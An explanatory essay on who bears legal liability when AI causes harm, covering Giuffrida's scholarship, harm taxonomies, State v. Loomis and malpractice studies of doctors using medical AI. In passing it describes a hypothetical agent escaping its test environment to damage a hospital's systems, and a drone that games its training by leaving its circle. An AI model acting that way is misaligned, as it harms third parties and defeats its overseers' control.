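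Calling AI a product would not help much if an AI agent harmed a stranger in a way no reasonable design could have prevented. Hawthorne raises the same doubt about negligence in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, since reasonable care may not eliminate the risk such agents pose to third parties. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, addresses this more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer.

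If an agent left its test environment and damaged a hospital's computers today, the hospital would probably have to show that the developer had been careless. Under the draft, depending on its final wording, the hospital might only have to show that the developer's model did the damage, though tracing the attack to that model could still be difficult. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators to go further and make both users and makers criminally and civilly liable. None of these federal proposals is law yet.

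### Rules for each type of harm

Another approach is to match the legal rule to the type of harm. Giuffrida takes this idea from Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019), which describes six main types of harm.

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable | A well-designed self-driving car cannot stop in time for someone who steps into the road |
| Deliberate least-cost | A car's programming gives cyclists less room in order to stay farther from other cars |
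| Defect-driven | A factory robot allegedly left its section and crushed a technician's head |
| Misuse | An owner alters a self-driving car to protect its passengers at the expense of bystanders |
| Unforeseen | A program learns that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care |
| Systemic | Car insurers' algorithms charge perfect drivers with poor credit more than terrible drivers with good credit |

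Giuffrida's list also includes collateral harms, which for Lemley and Casey means risks to things like privacy, the environment and people's livelihoods. She suggests no-fault compensation for unavoidable harms and a form of products liability for deliberate ones. One advantage is that a fund could pay people hurt in crashes that no reasonable design could have prevented, even though they have no design claim under the *Restatement*. Another is that a company that chose to give cyclists less room would have to defend that choice in court.

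Classifying a harm is difficult because a court must first know what happened. The flood from the dam might be defect-driven, unforeseen or the result of misuse, and the power company could not find out which. The types can also overlap. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after both the self-driving system and the backup driver failed to react. Lemley and Casey ask whether the driver should be responsible for failing to take over, or whether Uber was unreasonable to put the driver in that position. A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by assigning a whole class of accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, to a fund in advance.

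Lemley and Casey also explain why legal threats do not work on machines as they do on people. Most people don't want to go to jail, and courts can rely on that. A penalty will affect a robot's behavior only if the robot is programmed to weigh it, and even then the robot may respond in unwelcome ways. For example, engineers were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly toward the center. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle to reach the middle. Giuffrida adds that programmers would have to put a number on each competing priority, which is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

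This matters less than it may seem, because courts order companies to pay, and companies respond to costs, though not necessarily by making safer products. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) examines how legal incentives shape the behavior of profit-maximizing firms. Giuffrida cites it for the objection that a firm may accept the risk of harm and pass the cost on to its customers, which in her view removes any financial incentive to avoid the harm.

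Competition can preserve the incentive. Suppose one company's robot mowers cause an average of $50 of injuries each, and a rival spends $20 per mower on better sensors, which cuts injuries to $10. If both companies pay for all the harm they cause, the rival's total is $30 per mower against $50, so it can charge less. If only one victim in five recovers anything, the careless company pays $10 per mower, while the rival's total is $22. The objection is therefore strongest where victims rarely win, as Giuffrida expects with AI. Making harm easier to prove, as the EU directive does, would address this more directly than sorting harms into types.

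Lemley has since suggested another incentive. In Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, he says that "nobody" might currently be liable for a chatbot's harmful answers. He proposes making companies immune from suit if they follow a set of best practices and responsible for the harm if they ignore them. This would give developers a clear standard to meet. But people injured by a compliant company's system would get nothing from that company, and the list of best practices could go out of date, as Utah's digital signature law did.

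### Giuffrida's own position

Giuffrida takes a position at the end of the article, although she describes her survey as "free from normative implications". She suggests borrowing medicine's duty to "do no harm" as the organizing principle for the early days of AI. Lawmakers would concentrate on identifying and deterring "the major predictive harms" (she seems to mean predictable ones), and perhaps on compensating the victims. They would not attempt a full system of compensation, and they would have to keep reevaluating their choices. She concludes that some form of regulation is inevitable and "certainly desirable".

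Giuffrida sees drawbacks in every approach. Judges are used to adapting existing law and can deal with unexpected cases one at a time, but this leaves gaps in the law until new cases arise, and the uncertainty discourages investment. New rules written while the technology is still changing would contain mistakes. Lenient rules would leave more victims without compensation, but small developers could experiment without fear of large lawsuits.

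Giuffrida looks to ethics codes for guidance on what to regulate. The European Commission's expert group published guidelines in 2019 based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Beijing AI Principles of the same year appear to ask developers to obtain users' informed consent. She finds that private companies were doing most of this work in the United States, and she leaves open whether that is better than having governments do it.

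The maxim "do no harm" would not help a judge much, because by the time a case reaches court the harm has usually happened and the dispute is over who should pay. The maxim does not decide malpractice suits either. All surgeons cut people open, so courts ask whether the surgeon used reasonable skill and care. Ethics codes are a little more useful, because courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If the dam's AI had kept no usable record of its decisions, the homeowners could cite the principle of explicability. The power company could reply that the principle does not specify what to record. A statute requiring specific records would help the homeowners more, since in many states breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence.

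Giuffrida's proposal is mainly advice to legislators. It makes sense to deter predictable harms first, because companies can do little about dangers that nobody can foresee. But negligence and products liability already handle predictable harms best. Her proposal offers little to the victims with the weakest claims under existing law, whose injuries nobody foresaw or can trace.

Giuffrida does not appear to have chosen among the four answers since. In a podcast interview with Innovation Research Interchange, she discussed recent AI cases, the EU's AI Act and practical advice for businesses. The 2025 study of connected products comes closest to taking a side. It calls for a clear liability framework, which favors new rules, but only for cybersecurity.

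## When a doctor or judge relies on AI

Many AI systems only advise a person, who then makes the decision and may be held responsible for it. EU law sometimes requires a person to be involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. One exception is when the applicant has explicitly consented, but she can still ask for a human to review the decision.

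Giuffrida notes that this reviewer is another possible defendant. Suppose a bank's program rejects a baker's loan application because it has confused her with a bankrupt woman of the same name. If an employee confirms the rejection without opening her file, the baker can point to a simple act of carelessness, whatever went wrong inside the program. But the program's supplier can also blame the employee for missing the mistake. A token review also doesn't satisfy Article 22. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

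### Robot common sense

The 2019 article's remaining answer, "robot common sense", is for courts to adapt concepts such as reasonableness and foreseeability to AI systems that learn from their errors. Giuffrida adds that the simplest response to some of the harm may be for society to accept it, because compensation can be unfair when nobody knows who caused the harm and might slow the technology down.

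These ideas don't depend on one another. A court could decide how a reasonable doctor treats a computer's advice and still make someone pay for every careless mistake. Giuffrida is tentative. She wonders whether learning machines might prove less fallible than people but doubts that this holds in criminal justice, even though the precedent she cites for accepting the harm is a criminal case.

### *State v. Loomis*

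Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses connected with it. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender with people who have similar histories. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offense and of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime,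 Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how the program weighed each factor. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the scores had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures, because he could not check their accuracy, they described groups rather than him as an individual, and the program took his sex into account.

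In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On accuracy, the justices reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have challenged the answers and the scores. His opportunity to do so was limited, because he could check an answer that listed 12 previous arrests but could not find out how much those arrests had raised his score.

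The justices held that the group data did not violate Loomis's right to an individual sentence, because the score was only one factor among several. On the third argument, they accepted that a program that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and they found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

The justices also restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately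 that judges may consider the scores but not rely on them. Justice Abrahamson objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe even though they did not understand how COMPAS worked and needed help.

Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge had said, after the challenge, that it would have been the same without COMPAS. The restrictions are hard to apply in a close case. If the other factors support prison and probation equally, a score given any weight decides the sentence, and the judge can still formally comply by listing those other factors.

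### The undertone

Giuffrida accurately gives the court's main reasons, which were that a judge rather than the AI sentenced Loomis, that the score was one factor, and that Loomis could see the questions. She then finds an "undertone" in the opinion that human sentencing is full of flaws and that technology might at least get better. She concludes that "we should live with arguably inadequate AI" because its successors may be better than the alternative.

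The text offers some support for this, since the justices worried about decisions left to a judge's intuition and expected better tools. But they never held that a defendant must accept errors today so that later defendants get better predictions. They restricted the program's use at once because of its weaknesses. The improvements they described would also come from people, who would have to keep checking the tool and adjusting it as the population changed. The undertone is Giuffrida's inference, and the decision doesn't depend on it.

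Her inference also assumes that more experience makes a system better. Giuffrida concedes in a footnote that a system may instead entrench a bias and repeat it indefinitely. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 offenders in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime, but the police catch 60 percent of these repeat offenders in the first neighborhood and 30 percent in the second. For every 1,000 offenders, the records will show 180 new arrests in the first neighborhood and 90 in the second. A program trained on these records will rate offenders from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, and ten times as much of the same kind of data would not correct the mistake.

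COMPAS may not have improved on human judgment. The justices cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as higher risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Giuffrida cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

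*Loomis* is also a weak precedent for tort law. Loomis sought a new sentence, not damages, and American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings. The justices therefore had no reason to consider whether a person injured by AI should be compensated.

### Giuffrida's work with courts

Giuffrida has written about courts and technology since her 2004 article on European courtrooms. In 2019 she drew attention to an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which a Council of Europe commission had adopted in December 2018. The charter calls for data processing that people can access and understand, and for external audits. The first requirement would be hard to meet with a program whose formula is secret.

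More recently she served on the workgroup that produced the National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), a guide for court leaders. It covers three stages: setting up policies and oversight, running a first AI project, and learning from the results. Its case studies are a chatbot for court staff, a portal for monitoring guardianships and a system that processes electronic filings. Mistakes in most of this work are easier to correct than a wrong prison term. The guide also describes a 2024 Arizona rule that requires court personnel to have a human review all AI-generated material.

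The guide recommends a governance committee that asks not only whether a court can use a tool, but whether it should. The Wisconsin justices considered that question for COMPAS only after a judge had sentenced Loomis.

### Doctors and the standard of care

Patients can sue doctors, so medicine is a better test of how tort law treats people who rely on AI. Giuffrida and Treece's 2020 essay is about malpractice risk. A doctor who gets advice from AI can fall short of reasonable care by following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

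Suppose a man comes to an emergency room with chest pain. An AI system misses an abnormality in his heart trace and recommends sending him home. The doctor agrees, and the man dies of a heart attack that night. If a careful doctor would have noticed the abnormality, she was negligent, and the AI's advice does little to excuse her. If the abnormality was too subtle for a competent doctor to see, and the hospital had tested the system properly, she probably took reasonable care. His family would then have to claim against the developer or the hospital instead.

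The developer may reply that it told doctors to check the trace themselves. In most states, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Under a similar rule for AI, a doctor's involvement would weaken the claim against the developer.

In the opposite case, an AI flags a bleed on a brain scan. The radiologist sees no bleed and overrules the AI, and the patient suffers brain damage. If prompt treatment would have prevented the damage, factual cause is fairly easy to prove, because accepting the AI's finding would have led to treatment.

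Whether she was careless depends partly on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those along with 98 healthy scans. Only 18 of its 116 flags are right, so a radiologist who rejects a flag is usually correct. But a second look takes little time, and a missed bleed can kill. A jury might therefore excuse her for disagreeing with the AI but still blame her for not looking again.

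### How mock jurors judge these doctors

There have been too few real negligence cases over medical AI to show a pattern, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

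| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and ordinary practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Among Americans, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Following AI advice therefore gave doctors some protection even when the patient came to harm, and slightly more than following ordinary practice did.

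The ratings are not equivalent to verdicts, since participants heard no experts and did not deliberate. Every average is also above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful doctor could have made even the least popular decision. The analysis excludes nearly half of the 2,291 Americans who took part, because they did not finish the survey or failed attention checks.

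Two experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University are closer to the brain scan case. The first, from 2025, involved 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect. A radiologist's lawyer therefore has good reason to present evidence of the AI's false alarms.

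The second experiment, with 282 participants, varied when the radiologist read the scan. In one version she read it only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She missed the bleed in both, but mock jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient if she had read the scan only once, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

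These results fit the advice of Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she says that for now the safest use of AI is to confirm a doctor's own judgment, though jurors may come to see following the AI as the reasonable choice. Professional guidance could make the standard of care clearer. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, treats guidance from reputable bodies such as the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, as one of the things that inform reasonable care.

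If rejecting AI advice is legally riskier than accepting it, some doctors will accept advice they think is wrong. If the system learns from doctors' decisions, their agreement would then reinforce that advice, and its errors could become entrenched, as Giuffrida feared would happen in sentencing. One safeguard is to compare the advice with what later happened to the patients. In a viewpoint summarized in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors similarly propose that health care organizations track clinical outcomes, identify where AI works and fails, and share the results with doctors.
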